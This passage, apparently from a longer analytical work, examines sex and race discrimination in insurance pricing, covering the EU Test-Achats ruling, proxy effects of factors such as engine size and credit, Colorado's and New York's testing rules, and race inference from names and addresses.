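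Article 5(3) allowed no opt-out for pregnancy and maternity. Insurers may not charge men and women different premiums because of these costs, although only women incur them and insurers could easily produce the data. The rule is meant to create a cross-subsidy from men to women.

Lima Rego (2015), in *Insurance Segmentation as Unfair Discrimination*, traces the exception in Article 5(2) to a political compromise. In 2003 the European Commission had proposed a unisex rule that governments could postpone for up to six years but could not opt out of. The directive needed every government's approval, and some refused to give it without an opt-out. Every government then used the opt-out, at least for life insurance. Germany, France and Italy also let insurers price on sex in motor and health insurance, while Belgium limited the exception to life insurance.

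### The Test-Achats ruling

Test-Achats and two men asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the Belgian exception. According to Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization*, the men objected to paying more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. The Belgian court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 5(2) was valid.

Advising the Court of Justice before it ruled in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010) compared sex to race. Kokott argued that a health insurer could not charge people according to their skin colour, even if skin colour affected the risk of skin cancer, and that sex deserved the same protection because people can't influence it and, unlike age, it doesn't change naturally over a lifetime.

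Kokott's other main argument was that insurers use sex as a proxy for factors that are harder to record. How long people live depends heavily on their work, diet, smoking and exercise, and the link between these factors and sex has weakened. She argued that the convenience of using sex can't justify direct discrimination. The prospect of higher premiums for some customers can't justify it either, and lower premiums for the other sex would normally offset the increases. Kokott also cited *Manhart*, remarking that the court would be in good company if it ruled the same way.

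The argument about habits fails if sex still predicts deaths or accidents after an insurer has accounted for everything else it can measure. In that case, sex isn't merely a substitute for those other factors, and the comparison with race is the only argument left.

The court agreed that the exception was invalid but gave a much narrower reason. It held that EU lawmakers may choose when to act against inequality, but once they act, their measures must pursue that goal coherently. They may phase a rule in or allow limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the governments, argued that men and women with different risks are not in comparable situations, so different premiums do not treat like cases differently. The court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law in question. According to the directive's preamble, equal treatment requires unisex premiums, so the directive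 was based on the premise that men and women were comparable as insurance customers.

On that premise, Article 5(2) let insurers treat comparable people differently, and it set no end date. Governments had to review their exceptions but did not have to end them. The court held that an exception of unlimited duration worked against the directive's purpose and was incompatible with the sex equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

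### Criticism of the reasoning

The main legal criticism is that the court never decided whether pricing by sex violates fundamental rights. Lima Rego doesn't oppose the result and calls the logic impeccable, but points out that the judges relied on the directive's premise that men and women are comparable instead of examining it themselves. They might have ruled differently if the directive had stated that men and women with different risks are not comparable, instead of setting a unisex rule and then an exception to it. Schanze accuses the judges of taking "the easy way out" by deleting the exception without examining the rule's doubtful premises. A commentator in Solicitors Journal complains of "meagre and inadequate reasoning".

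The critics seem right that the judgment depends on the directive's wording. Kokott had accepted that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive, and then there would have been no unisex rule for an exception to contradict. The Commission also treated the wording as decisive when it explained why the ruling didn't threaten its 2008 proposal on age and disability. That proposal would have classed certain price differences as non-discriminatory from the start, so they would not count as exceptions to equal treatment. Under the judgment's reasoning, insurers could then be allowed to use age but not sex, even if equally good data supported both.

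Kokott had recommended a three-year transition, after which the unisex rule would also govern future premiums under existing policies. The court instead chose 21 December 2012, the date the governments' five-year reviews were due. Lima Rego cites a report by the EU's insurance supervisor that 25 of the 28 member states had changed their laws by December 2013 and that the other three were still passing legislation.

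### What insurers may still do with sex

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) set out how it expected insurers to comply, but leave the final interpretation to the court. The unisex rule applies to new contracts and to old ones that both sides agree to extend, but not to policies that renew automatically. A man who bought life insurance in 2011 could therefore keep paying the higher price for men.

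For new contracts, the rule prevents sex from changing an individual's premium, but insurers may still collect this information and use it to calculate reserves (the money they set aside for future claims), buy reinsurance and set the overall level of their prices. Suppose men cost an insurer €500 a year on average and women €400. With equal numbers of each, the insurer needs €450 per customer. If the share of men rises to 70%, it needs €470. An insurer that ignored sex would learn of the change only when the claims came in.

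Denuit and colleagues describe this as the difference between a technical premium, which an insurer calculates as accurately as possible for its own use, and the commercial premium it charges. In the EU, sex usually affects the technical premium, but insurers are not allowed to use it to set the commercial one. An insurer can subtract one from the other to see how much each kind of customer pays to or receives from everyone else.

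Insurers may also aim their advertising at one sex, although they generally can't refuse customers because of their sex. Average prices can therefore differ between women and men across the market even if every insurer charges both the same. Suppose two insurers have 1,000 customers each, with women making up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. With the same costs as before, the first breaks even at €420 and the second at €480. Each charges all its customers the same, so independence holds within each company, but across the market women pay €432 on average and men €468. Men at the more expensive insurer would have good reason to switch, so the gap might not last.

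Insurers are also allowed to use sex in medical underwriting. A family history of breast cancer, for example, has different implications for a woman's health than for a man's, so an insurer that prices on family history has to know the applicant's sex. The Commission presents this as pricing on health and not on sex, but a man and a woman who report the same family history can still pay different amounts.

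The ruling didn't apply to workplace pensions either. A separate directive allows those schemes to pay men and women different benefits when actuarial factors justify it, and the Commission concluded that Test-Achats had no legal effect on that provision. The European rules are therefore almost the reverse of the American ones. A European who buys an annuity independently gets a unisex rate, while an employer's scheme may sometimes vary the pension by sex.

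### Engine size and body size

The directive also forbids indirect discrimination, but an insurer can justify a neutral factor that disadvantages one sex if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. The Commission concluded that factors correlated with sex remain lawful if they are "true risk factors in their own right". For example, it says motor insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's size or weight, which would mainly separate men from women.

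Engine size is arguably more than a substitute for sex. Schanze recalls that German car insurers in the 1960s set premiums by the car's horsepower and did not use the driver's sex.

The rule leaves part of the price gap between men and women in place. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers, with three-quarters of the men and one-quarter of the women driving cars with large engines. A large engine adds €200 to anyone's expected loss, and a man's expected loss is €40 higher than that of a woman with the same engine.

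| Tariff | Small engine, women | Small engine, men | Large engine, women | Large engine, men | Average, women | Average, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and engine | €300 | €340 | €500 | €540 | €350 | €490 | €140 |
| Engine, sex left out | €310 | €310 | €530 | €530 | €365 | €475 | €110 |
| Engine, proxy effect removed | €320 | €320 | €520 | €520 | €370 | €470 | €100 |
| Flat price | €420 | €420 | €420 | €420 | €420 | €420 | €0 |

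The unisex rule forbids only the tariff that uses sex. Leaving sex out cuts the gap by €30, and the remaining €110 is compatible with the Commission's test because engine size affects claims. Independence would require the flat price if engine size were the only factor, but neither the directive nor the guidelines require this. If the insurer could also price on body size, it could restore much of the lost €30, since most tall or heavy drivers are men. The ban on such factors therefore matters, but it prevents a smaller part of the gap than engine size explains.

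The guidelines also leave a difficulty in the middle of the table, because they address whether an insurer may use engine size but not how much it may charge for it. When the insurer leaves sex out, a large engine adds €220 to the price instead of €200, which is proxy discrimination through a factor that passes the Commission's test. A lawyer could argue that the extra €20 isn't "necessary", since the insurer could calculate a price without it, but the guidelines don't prescribe a calculation. Denuit and colleagues suggest that an insurer that wants to comply with the spirit of the law as well as the letter could test its use of such a factor.

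### German motor premiums

*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) estimated how large these proxy effects might be, using a German insurer's motor liability policies from 2011, the year before the ban took effect. The sample included only policies with a single driver, covering about 24,600 men and 13,100 women. Men paid €470 a year on average and women €457, a much smaller difference than the public argument about young drivers might suggest.

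The average difference is small, but its direction changes with age. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, women paid €129 less than men with the same car, mileage and other rating factors. Women paid €8 more than men between ages 41 and 45, and €37 more between 71 and 75. A unisex rule should therefore lower premiums for young men and older women and raise them for young women and older men.

The researchers then simulated two unisex tariffs. One left sex out, which they expected most insurers to do because it predicts risk better than the other tariff. The other used a method from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, which gives essentially the discrimination-free price, with weights matching the proportions of men and women in each age group.

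For drivers between 26 and 65, the tariff that only dropped sex was almost identical to the one that also removed its proxy effects. The two differed for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women, who would pay less under the first. Engine power helps explain this difference, since men aged 21 to 25 drove cars averaging 78 kilowatts and women of that age drove cars averaging 59. The correlation between engine power and sex in this age group was stronger than for any other factor and age group the study compared. If the insurer only dropped sex, young women could therefore keep some of their old discount through lower premiums for less powerful cars.

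Dropping sex from the model reduced the correlation between predicted and actual premiums only from 0.838 to 0.836. Aseervatham and colleagues take this as further evidence that other factors easily capture the effect of sex, but the reduction would also be small if sex mattered little to most people's premiums. Their comparison of the two unisex tariffs is better evidence because it isolates the proxy effect.

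A separate simulation with invented data varied the correlation between a permitted factor and sex. At a correlation of 0.6, leaving sex out preserved roughly 30% of the gap produced by using it directly. The strongest correlation in the German data was about half as strong. An insurer could preserve more of the gap if its data revealed more about sex than the German data did, or if it let the effect of each factor vary with age.

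All these results come from prices set before the ban. The study assumes that the old prices reflected risk and that the mix of customers would stay the same. It therefore predicts what a compliant tariff would look like but doesn't measure what insurers did. The researchers had tried to build a tariff from accident data instead, but one year of claims was too little to reproduce the insurer's pricing.

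Early reports on actual prices in Germany were gloomy. Schanze cites a Süddeutsche Zeitung article from January 2013 headlined "More expensive for all". It described a study that found little gain for the sex that had previously paid more and dramatic increases for some customers in the cheaper group. The article appeared only three weeks after the rule took effect, and customers had rushed to buy policies under the old tariffs the previous autumn, so it is weak evidence of where prices settled.

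Unisex prices might exceed the average of the old prices for men and women. Aseervatham and colleagues report that the consultancy Oxera found such a mark-up in Belgian and Dutch motor insurance. Oxera suggested that this was because insurers had to pay for new systems and were unsure how many men and women they would attract. Both reasons should matter much less once insurers have changed their systems and know their new customers.

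### British motor premiums

Before the ban, the British government predicted that young women's car insurance could cost up to 25% more and men's could cost 10% less. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) reviewed the ban's effects but could not confirm either figure. Data were scarce, so it relied mostly on interviews with insurers, trade associations and price comparison websites. It concluded that insurers were very unlikely to be using sex in individual prices and that the costs of the change had faded.

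The Treasury also warned that the final prices paid by men and women can't be used to judge whether the policy worked. Insurers had found new ways to measure risk, particularly telematics, which records how people drive. If careful drivers get discounts and more of them are women, women will pay less on average even when insurers follow the rule. The warning is sound if the policy's aim is to stop insurers from using sex to set premiums, but someone who wanted premiums to be independent of sex would want to measure the remaining difference.

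The comparison site GoCompare analysed seven million quotes from between November 2012 and November 2013 to compare prices before and after the ban (Newcastle University, 2016). Premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9, far less than the predicted 25%. But premiums were falling generally, so young women's premiums might have fallen without the ban. Isolating its effect would require comparing their prices with those of similar men over the same period. Newcastle University also notes that the court didn't tell insurers to raise women's premiums, since they could have complied by lowering men's.

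A more direct test is whether insurers changed the weight they gave to factors correlated with sex. The economist Stephen McDonald compared online quotes for drivers in different occupations before and after the ban. Among young drivers, prices for male-dominated occupations rose relative to those for female-dominated ones, as one would expect if insurers had partly replaced sex with occupation in setting prices.

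Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency, rejected this kind of interpretation in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. It argued that occupation helps insurers understand a customer's driving habits and lifestyle, and that they had used it long before the ban. Both claims are compatible with McDonald's. Engine size in the example above is also a valid factor, yet its price rises by €20 too much when the insurer stops using sex. The relevant evidence is the change in the weight of occupation when sex is removed, which its long history as a rating factor doesn't explain.

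Differences between men's and women's average quotes have persisted. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone acknowledges that customers with the title "Mr" often get higher quotes, and attributes this to average differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. If so, the quotes comply with the unisex rule but fail independence. It is unclear from the comparison whether insurers charge more for these factors than the factors justify.

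### A simulated ban for annuities

In annuities, women had more to gain from the rule. ABI (2010), a report commissioned by the British insurers' trade association, gives typical rates for a 65-year-old with £100,000. A man could buy an income of £6,510 a year and a woman £6,111. If equal numbers of men and women bought the same annuity and the insurer's total cost stayed the same, a unisex rate would be about £6,304 a year, which is £206 less for each man and £193 more for each woman.

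This calculation assumes that everyone buys the same contract. Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild dropped that assumption in a 2009 simulation of the British annuity market. At the time, people with tax-favoured pension savings had to buy an annuity but could choose its form. The economists estimated how lifespans varied among men and among women, modelled how much people would value different patterns of payment, and worked out which contracts insurers would offer with and without a ban on pricing by sex.

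"Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation" found that a ban on gender-based annuity pricing would still move money from men to women, but perhaps only half as much as if insurers had to sell a single standard policy. Insurers can design annuities that appeal to people with different life expectancies. Someone who expects to die relatively young may prefer larger payments in the early years, while someone who expects to live long will give up early income for more later. More men than women choose the first kind, so men can still avoid part of the subsidy even though each contract has a unisex price. The estimated efficiency loss, which arises because some people accept a less suitable pattern of payments, was small compared with the transfer.

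The simulation assumes that people must buy some kind of annuity. Britain has since let savers take their money in other ways, so a man who dislikes the unisex rate can now choose not to buy an annuity. This makes adverse selection a greater danger than in the model.

### The AI Act and insurance pricing

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which it classifies as high-risk. These high-risk duties don't cover motor or home insurance, so they don't apply to the engine-size problem.

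A company that develops such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. It must also examine the data used to build the system for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. An insurer must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must tell customers when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

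These duties could reveal proxy effects that the 2011 guidelines leave insurers to check for themselves. But the act doesn't define a permitted price gap or require equal price distributions. A life insurer whose unisex tariff charges men more on average because more of them smoke would have to look for bias, but could keep the difference if smoking justified it. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" package of amendments postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

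## Outcome testing in Colorado and New York

European rules determine which factors an insurer may use, but not how large a price gap those factors may create. In 2021 Colorado passed SB21-169, a law about the gap itself. Milliman's *Protecting consumers* (2024) calls it the first of its kind in the United States. The bill was contested, with final votes of 41 to 23 in the House and 19 to 13 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

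The act forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It focuses mainly on external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and court records, which supplements the information insurers traditionally ask for. The state's insurance commissioner must write rules, one line of insurance at a time, on how insurers can show that they have tested their use of such data.

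### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), unfair discrimination includes the use of external data, or a model containing it, when three conditions hold:

- The data or model is correlated with a protected class.
- Its use results in a "disproportionately negative outcome" for that class.
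- The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

The last condition allows risk-based pricing. Under the original mileage tariff, an insurer might measure mileage with a tracking device, which Colorado now treats as external data. B's drivers pay $120 more on average, but they also cost the insurer $120 more, so the difference in premiums doesn't exceed what losses explain, and the tariff is lawful.

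It is unclear how much risk-based pricing the condition allows. In a letter to the commissioner, the American Academy of Actuaries (2022), a professional association, asked how to measure the correlation, what counts as disproportionate, and what "reasonable correlation" means. It also urged him to let insurers keep basing prices on expected cost, arguing that a difference in average prices between groups isn't necessarily unfair if their costs differ.

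The letter suggested two possible tests for property and car insurance. An insurer could show that its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, is about the same for each group. Or it could build a discrimination-free price using the method of Lindholm and colleagues. The letter presents these as two of many acceptable methods, but they can give opposite answers. In the variant of the mileage example where B's drivers cost $60 more at each mileage, the results are:

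| Tariff | Loss ratio, A | Loss ratio, B | Extra charge for heavy driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 100% | 100% | $300 |
| Unaware | 94% | 105% | $325 |
| Discrimination-free | 92% | 106% | $300 |

The discrimination-free tariff corrects the unaware tariff's $25 overcharge for heavy driving but widens the gap between the two groups' loss ratios. Under both tariffs, group B has higher premiums but also a higher loss ratio, so its drivers already get more expected cover per dollar of premium than group A's.

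So a regulator would clear the unaware tariff if the test is whether B's higher premiums exceed B's higher losses, but not if the test is whether heavy drivers pay more than heavy driving adds to losses. The statute's wording fits either test. It refers to the outcome for a class, which suggests comparing groups, but it also ties that outcome to the use of particular data, which suggests examining each factor.

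Other parts of the act confirm that legislators weren't aiming for independence. The commissioner must consider how any rule would affect insurers' solvency. Life insurers may keep using medical information and family history that bear directly on how long people live, and have to test them only if they feed into a model that also uses external data. The act also leaves in place an older provision that, as the American Academy of Actuaries points out, permits pricing by sex under certain conditions, even though sex is a protected class.

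### The 2023 draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance started with life insurance. It released a draft testing rule on 27 September 2023 and allowed a month for comments, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covers only race and ethnicity. Milliman explains that the division chose these because a statistical method can infer them from data insurers already have.

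The insurer first estimates the race or ethnicity of every applicant it assessed using external data. It then runs a logistic regression of whether it approved each application and a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover. Both include indicators for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, with White applicants as the baseline. The insurer may control for five other variables: policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

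Testing stops if a group's result doesn't differ from that of White applicants at the usual level of statistical significance (a p-value below 0.05). It also stops if the difference is less than five percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums. A larger difference leads to a further test for the external variables responsible.

This screening stage is a loose version of conditional demographic parity. It compares averages instead of whole distributions, treats five factors as legitimate, and ignores small gaps. It is the part of the Colorado scheme that comes closest to testing for independence.

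The 5% premium threshold is, oddly, measured against the average for all policies, which includes the group being tested, while the significance test compares each group with White customers. If Hispanic customers held 40% of the policies and paid 8% more than everyone else, they would pay only 4.7% more than the overall average, and the insurer would not have to test further.

Small insurers may also pass because they have too few applicants for a gap to be statistically significant. Suppose a company approves 180 of 200 White applicants and 16 of 20 Black applicants. The gap is ten points, twice the threshold, but the p-value is about 0.18. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) raised this problem in its comments on the draft, and also pointed out that almost any gap becomes significant in a very large sample. The five-point threshold addresses only the problem with large samples.

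### Estimating race from names and addresses

Colorado doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race. The draft instead prescribes a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines census data on where people live with lists of first names and surnames. In simplified form, the probability that a person belongs to race r is proportional to

P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(area | r).

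Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White. The applicant's first name is twice as common among White people as among Black people, and the share of the Black population living in the applicant's area is three times the share of the White population living there. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 60/40 × 1/2 × 3, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%.

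An insurer could count this applicant as 0.69 of a Black applicant and 0.31 of a White one, or entirely as Black. Milliman notes that the draft is unclear about which method insurers should use. The American Academy of Actuaries warned that this choice, and the choice between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, could change whether an insurer appears to discriminate.

Errors in classification usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates eight points apart, and one in five people in each estimated category belongs to the other group. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured gap is 4.8 points, just under the threshold. But the errors may not be random, because the method uses addresses. White residents of mostly Black areas are more likely to be counted as Black, so if the insurer charges more in those areas, the estimate could exaggerate the racial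 gap.

### Comparing coefficients with and without race

An insurer that exceeds the threshold has to run two more regressions. Both use all its traditional and external variables, and the second also includes estimated race. If the coefficient of an external variable differs between the two, the draft treats that variable, and any model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory.

Suppose a life insurer has 1,000 customers in group A and 1,000 in group B, and the two groups are alike in all five control variables. Weak credit adds $0.50 per $1,000 of cover to anyone's expected claims. Members of B also have more severe illnesses on average, which adds $0.24 whatever their credit. Within each group, people with weak credit are no sicker than the rest.

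Underwriters set the medical tariff in the table by reading medical reports and charging for the severity of each illness. The insurer's regression data don't record severity. The credit tariff is based on credit alone.

| | Good credit, A | Good credit, B | Weak credit, A | Weak credit, B | Average, A | Average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 800 | 400 | 200 | 600 | | |
| Average premium, medical tariff | $2.00 | $2.24 | $2.50 | $2.74 | $2.10 | $2.54 |
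| Average premium, credit tariff | $2.08 | $2.08 | $2.68 | $2.68 | $2.20 | $2.44 |

Under the medical tariff, each class's premium equals its expected claims. Customers in B pay 9% more than the overall average of $2.32, so the insurer has to compare the regression coefficients with and without race. Without race, customers with good credit pay $2.08 on average and those with weak credit pay $2.68, so the coefficient for weak credit is $0.60. With race included, the coefficient for weak credit falls to $0.50, and the coefficient for belonging to B is $0.24. Because including race changes the coefficient for weak credit, the insurer's use of credit counts as unfair discrimination.

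The size of the shift follows a standard formula:

coefficient without race − coefficient with race = race coefficient × difference in B's share between weak and good credit.

Here the shift is $0.24 × (75% − 33.3%), or $0.10. With more variables, the last term becomes the coefficient of credit in a regression that predicts race from all of them. The shift is zero only if race has no remaining association with the premium, or if credit has none with race once the other variables are known. In real data neither association is ever exactly zero, so almost every external variable would fail.

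The American Academy of Actuaries made the same objection. Regression coefficients are estimated jointly, so adding a variable often changes the other coefficients, and an insurer could fail the test for purely mathematical reasons.

The problem is worse for approvals, because in a logistic regression, controlling for race can change a variable's coefficient even when the variable isn't correlated with race. Suppose half the people in each group have weak credit. In group A, the insurer approves 80% of those with good credit and 50% of those with weak credit. In group B, it approves 50% and 20%. Good credit multiplies the odds of approval by four in both groups. But with the groups combined, the approval rates are 65% and 35%, and good credit multiplies the odds by only about 3.4. The draft would treat credit as unfairly discriminatory, although credit doesn't meet the statute's first condition,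 a correlation with a protected class.

### What the comparison misses

The credit tariff shows the opposite failure, in which a tariff that discriminates by proxy passes the test. Customers with weak credit pay $0.60 more, although weak credit adds only $0.50 to anyone's expected claims. The other $0.10 is proxy discrimination. B's customers pay 5.2% more than average, which is enough to require the further test. But because credit completely explains the premiums, its coefficient is $0.60 with or without race and the race coefficient is zero, so the insurer passes.

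This happens because the draft applies the comparison to premiums, which the insurer calculates. If the regression includes everything in the tariff and has the right form, it reproduces the tariff, whether or not the tariff is fair. The coefficients shift only when the regression omits part of the tariff or has the wrong form. In this example, the test therefore flags the use of credit in the tariff that charges the right amount for it and passes it in the tariff that charges too much.

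Comparing coefficients in a regression of claims would work better. In both cases, the apparent cost of weak credit would fall from $0.60 to $0.50 when race was added, and the regulator could then check which figure the insurer charges. But few life insurance customers die in any one year, so an insurer might need many years of data, or data from other states, before the estimates were reliable.

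### Two conflicts with the statute

The comparison omits the condition that allows risk-based pricing. It uses no loss data, so an insurer can't argue that a variable's effect on a group is reasonable given the cost of insuring that group. The draft also sets no minimum size for the change in a variable's coefficient when race is added, and no rule about its direction. A variable fails even if its coefficient rises, which would mean that leaving race out had understated the variable's effect on premiums. Finally, the draft requires insurers to start fixing the problem immediately, while the statute allows a reasonable period to do so.

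Under the draft, insurers would reach this stage only if a gap of 5% or more remained after five controls. Those controls don't include health, which is one of the main things life insurers price on, so the remaining gap could reflect ordinary differences in risk and wouldn't by itself be a good reason for suspicion.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, an illness doubles the premium, and 10% of A and 30% of B have it. B's average premium is then 8% above the overall average, even if the insurer's external data don't affect anyone's price. The screening stage attributes the whole difference to race. The American Academy of Actuaries asked the division how it had chosen the controls and suggested that health history would be an appropriate addition.

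The second stage includes medical information along with every other traditional factor, so if it were reliable, leaving health out of the first stage might do little harm. An insurer whose gap came entirely from health would face extra work and then be cleared. But because almost any shift in a coefficient counts in the second stage, the false alarm from the first would probably turn into a finding of discrimination.

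Health differences between racial groups partly reflect unequal access to medical care, so someone who objects to pricing the effects of past injustice might choose not to control for health. But the statute expressly protects the use of medical information with a direct link to mortality, so the division would need a different law to take that approach.

### The life insurers' alternative

Life insurers had objected to Colorado's approach before the testing draft appeared. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, called an early draft of the division's separate governance rule "extremely prescriptive" and said its level of detail appeared unworkable. The testing draft is, if anything, more prescriptive, because it specifies the regressions, the controls and the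 method for estimating race.

The ACLI later wrote its own testing rule, which let insurers choose how to infer race and compare the results of several methods. In a July letter, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed this flexibility but questioned whether to start with a regression, since Colorado might not have enough life insurance applications for a statistically significant result. The Academy also suggested requiring insurers to identify only variables that contribute "materially" to a discriminatory result. This change would solve much of the problem with the division's comparison, although someone would still have to decide what was material.

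In September, after a public meeting on the ACLI's draft, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with speakers who thought premiums were generally a poor outcome to test, because premiums depend on many things outside the models. This objection differs from the one illustrated by the credit tariff, but both are reasons to test the model's predictions against claims instead of testing the final price.

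### Where Colorado's rules stand

Colorado has made more progress on governance than on testing. Its governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect for life insurers in November 2023. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that the state finalised an extension to car and health insurers on 20 August 2025, and the extended version took effect that October.

Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, an insurer that uses external data must have a board-supervised system for detecting and correcting racial discrimination. It has to keep an inventory of its data sources and models, monitor whether the models become less accurate, and give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. It remains responsible for any score or model it buys from another company. An officer must sign a yearly report on compliance, or the insurer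 must submit a plan for correcting its failures.

The extension was controversial among car insurers. According to Milliman, consumer groups wanted the life insurance framework applied to car insurance almost unchanged, while industry groups replied that car insurers have long used factors, such as where a car is kept, that might count as external data in other types of insurance. The final rule counts both location and telematics as external data for car insurers. So when an insurer replaces a crude factor with measurements of how customers drive, as regulators elsewhere have encouraged, the rule covers the new data.

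The regulation also requires insurers to describe the tests they have carried out under the division's requirements, but the division hasn't issued those requirements. In October 2024 it excused life insurers from this part of that year's report. A year later it extended the waiver to the 2025 report but still expected later reports to include the tests (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Concerning the Quantitative Testing Reporting Requirement for Life Insurers*, 2024, as reissued).

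The division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 and waived the description for life, car and health insurers until it adopts a testing rule for each line, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The 2023 draft had called for the first test results by April 2024, but there was still no sign of a final rule in early December 2026.

Colorado insurers must therefore maintain a system for detecting unfair discrimination without an official way to measure it. The commissioner can still investigate an insurer's use of data, but the public may learn little from the results. The statute makes the documents insurers submit confidential and keeps them out of private lawsuits, though the commissioner may publish aggregate figures.

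### New York's circular letter

New York chose guidance instead of a new statute. Its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter 7 on 11 July 2024, after publishing a draft that January. Gaul and Potesky (2024) explain in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* that the letter sets out what the department expects of insurers that use external data, AI or other predictive models. The letter covers underwriting and pricing, whereas Colorado's governance rule also covers marketing and claims.

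The letter's test resembles HUD's three-step test for home insurance, but the insurer applies it to itself. As Mayer Brown (2024) describes it, the insurer checks whether its data or models have a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If they do, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it has one, it must look for a less discriminatory alternative.

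Like the last condition in Colorado's definition, the explanation lets an insurer defend a gap by pointing to risk. But the search for an alternative goes further, because an insurer that searched seriously could find the proxy effect that Colorado's comparison of coefficients misses. Under the credit tariff, B's customers pay $0.24 more than A's on average, and the insurer can explain that people with weak credit have higher claims. A discrimination-free version would charge $2.12 for good credit and $2.62 for weak credit, which would bring in the same revenue and reduce the gap to $0.20.

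An insurer needs information about race to test whether its outcomes differ by race. Mayer Brown reports that New York's Department of Financial Services doesn't expect insurers to collect more personal data for testing. They may use the data they have, or infer membership of a protected class with accepted statistical methods. Insurers can therefore adopt better methods than BIFSG as they appear, but two insurers with identical customers could choose different methods and reach different conclusions about whether they have a problem.

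Both states exempt some traditional records from the definition of external data. New York's list, as quoted in Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), consists of driving records, prescription data, criminal history searches and information from MIB, a company through which insurers share information about applicants. Colorado's draft exempts much the same records, but limits criminal history to adult felony convictions related to mortality. Criminal records may reflect how heavily the police patrol different neighbourhoods. A test of independence would still count their effect on prices, because it measures the price gap between groups regardless of whether traditional or new factors cause it.

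### Proposals in other states

Connecticut may be the next state to require testing. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) describes a proposal that would require insurers to keep testing their AI systems and to have ways of halting unauthorised actions by them. In a 2024 bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, the Connecticut Insurance Department had reminded companies that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws, including those on unfair discrimination. A duty to keep testing would be more demanding. But testing can mean checking for errors as well as for unequal outcomes, so the proposal won't necessarily lead to a test like Colorado's.

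State regulators are also working together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes an expanded pilot programme for evaluating how insurers use AI. The programme could give regulators a common way to examine insurers' models, but they would still have to decide how large a gap between groups can be justified by differences in risk.

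## Race and car insurance prices: three measurements

Regulators need to know how much of a racial price gap comes from differences in risk before they can decide how large a gap those differences can justify. Three substantial attempts have been made to measure this in car insurance. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, studied credit scores. Reporters, and later two academics, studied quotes from Illinois. In Britain, a charity and then the financial regulator studied the prices paid by people from ethnic minorities or people living near them.

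Part of a price gap may come from factors that predict claims in their own right, and part from proxy effects. In real data, some of the gap usually remains unexplained. This may be because insurers overcharge one group, or only because the researchers lack some of the information insurers use.

### How well credit scores predict claims

An insurer calculates a credit-based insurance score from someone's credit history, including late payments, debts and applications for new credit. It uses the score to predict claims, not missed payments. American car insurers began using these scores in the mid-1990s, and in 2003 Congress ordered a study of their effects, including whether they act as a proxy for race. The FTC published the study in 2007 as *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*.

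The FTC obtained data on policies from five companies that together had 27% of the market in 2000. The full sample had 1.4 million policies, all in force at some point between July 2000 and June 2001. Insurers don't record race, so the FTC added information on race and ethnicity from the Social Security Administration, along with the typical income of each customer's neighbourhood. It weighted the data to represent car owners across the country.

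Scores predicted claims well. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much a year on drivers in the lowest tenth of scores as on those in the highest tenth. After the FTC controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Drivers with low scores claimed more often, but for most types of cover their claims were no larger. Scores predict much less about any one driver, since even the lowest tenth made only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars.

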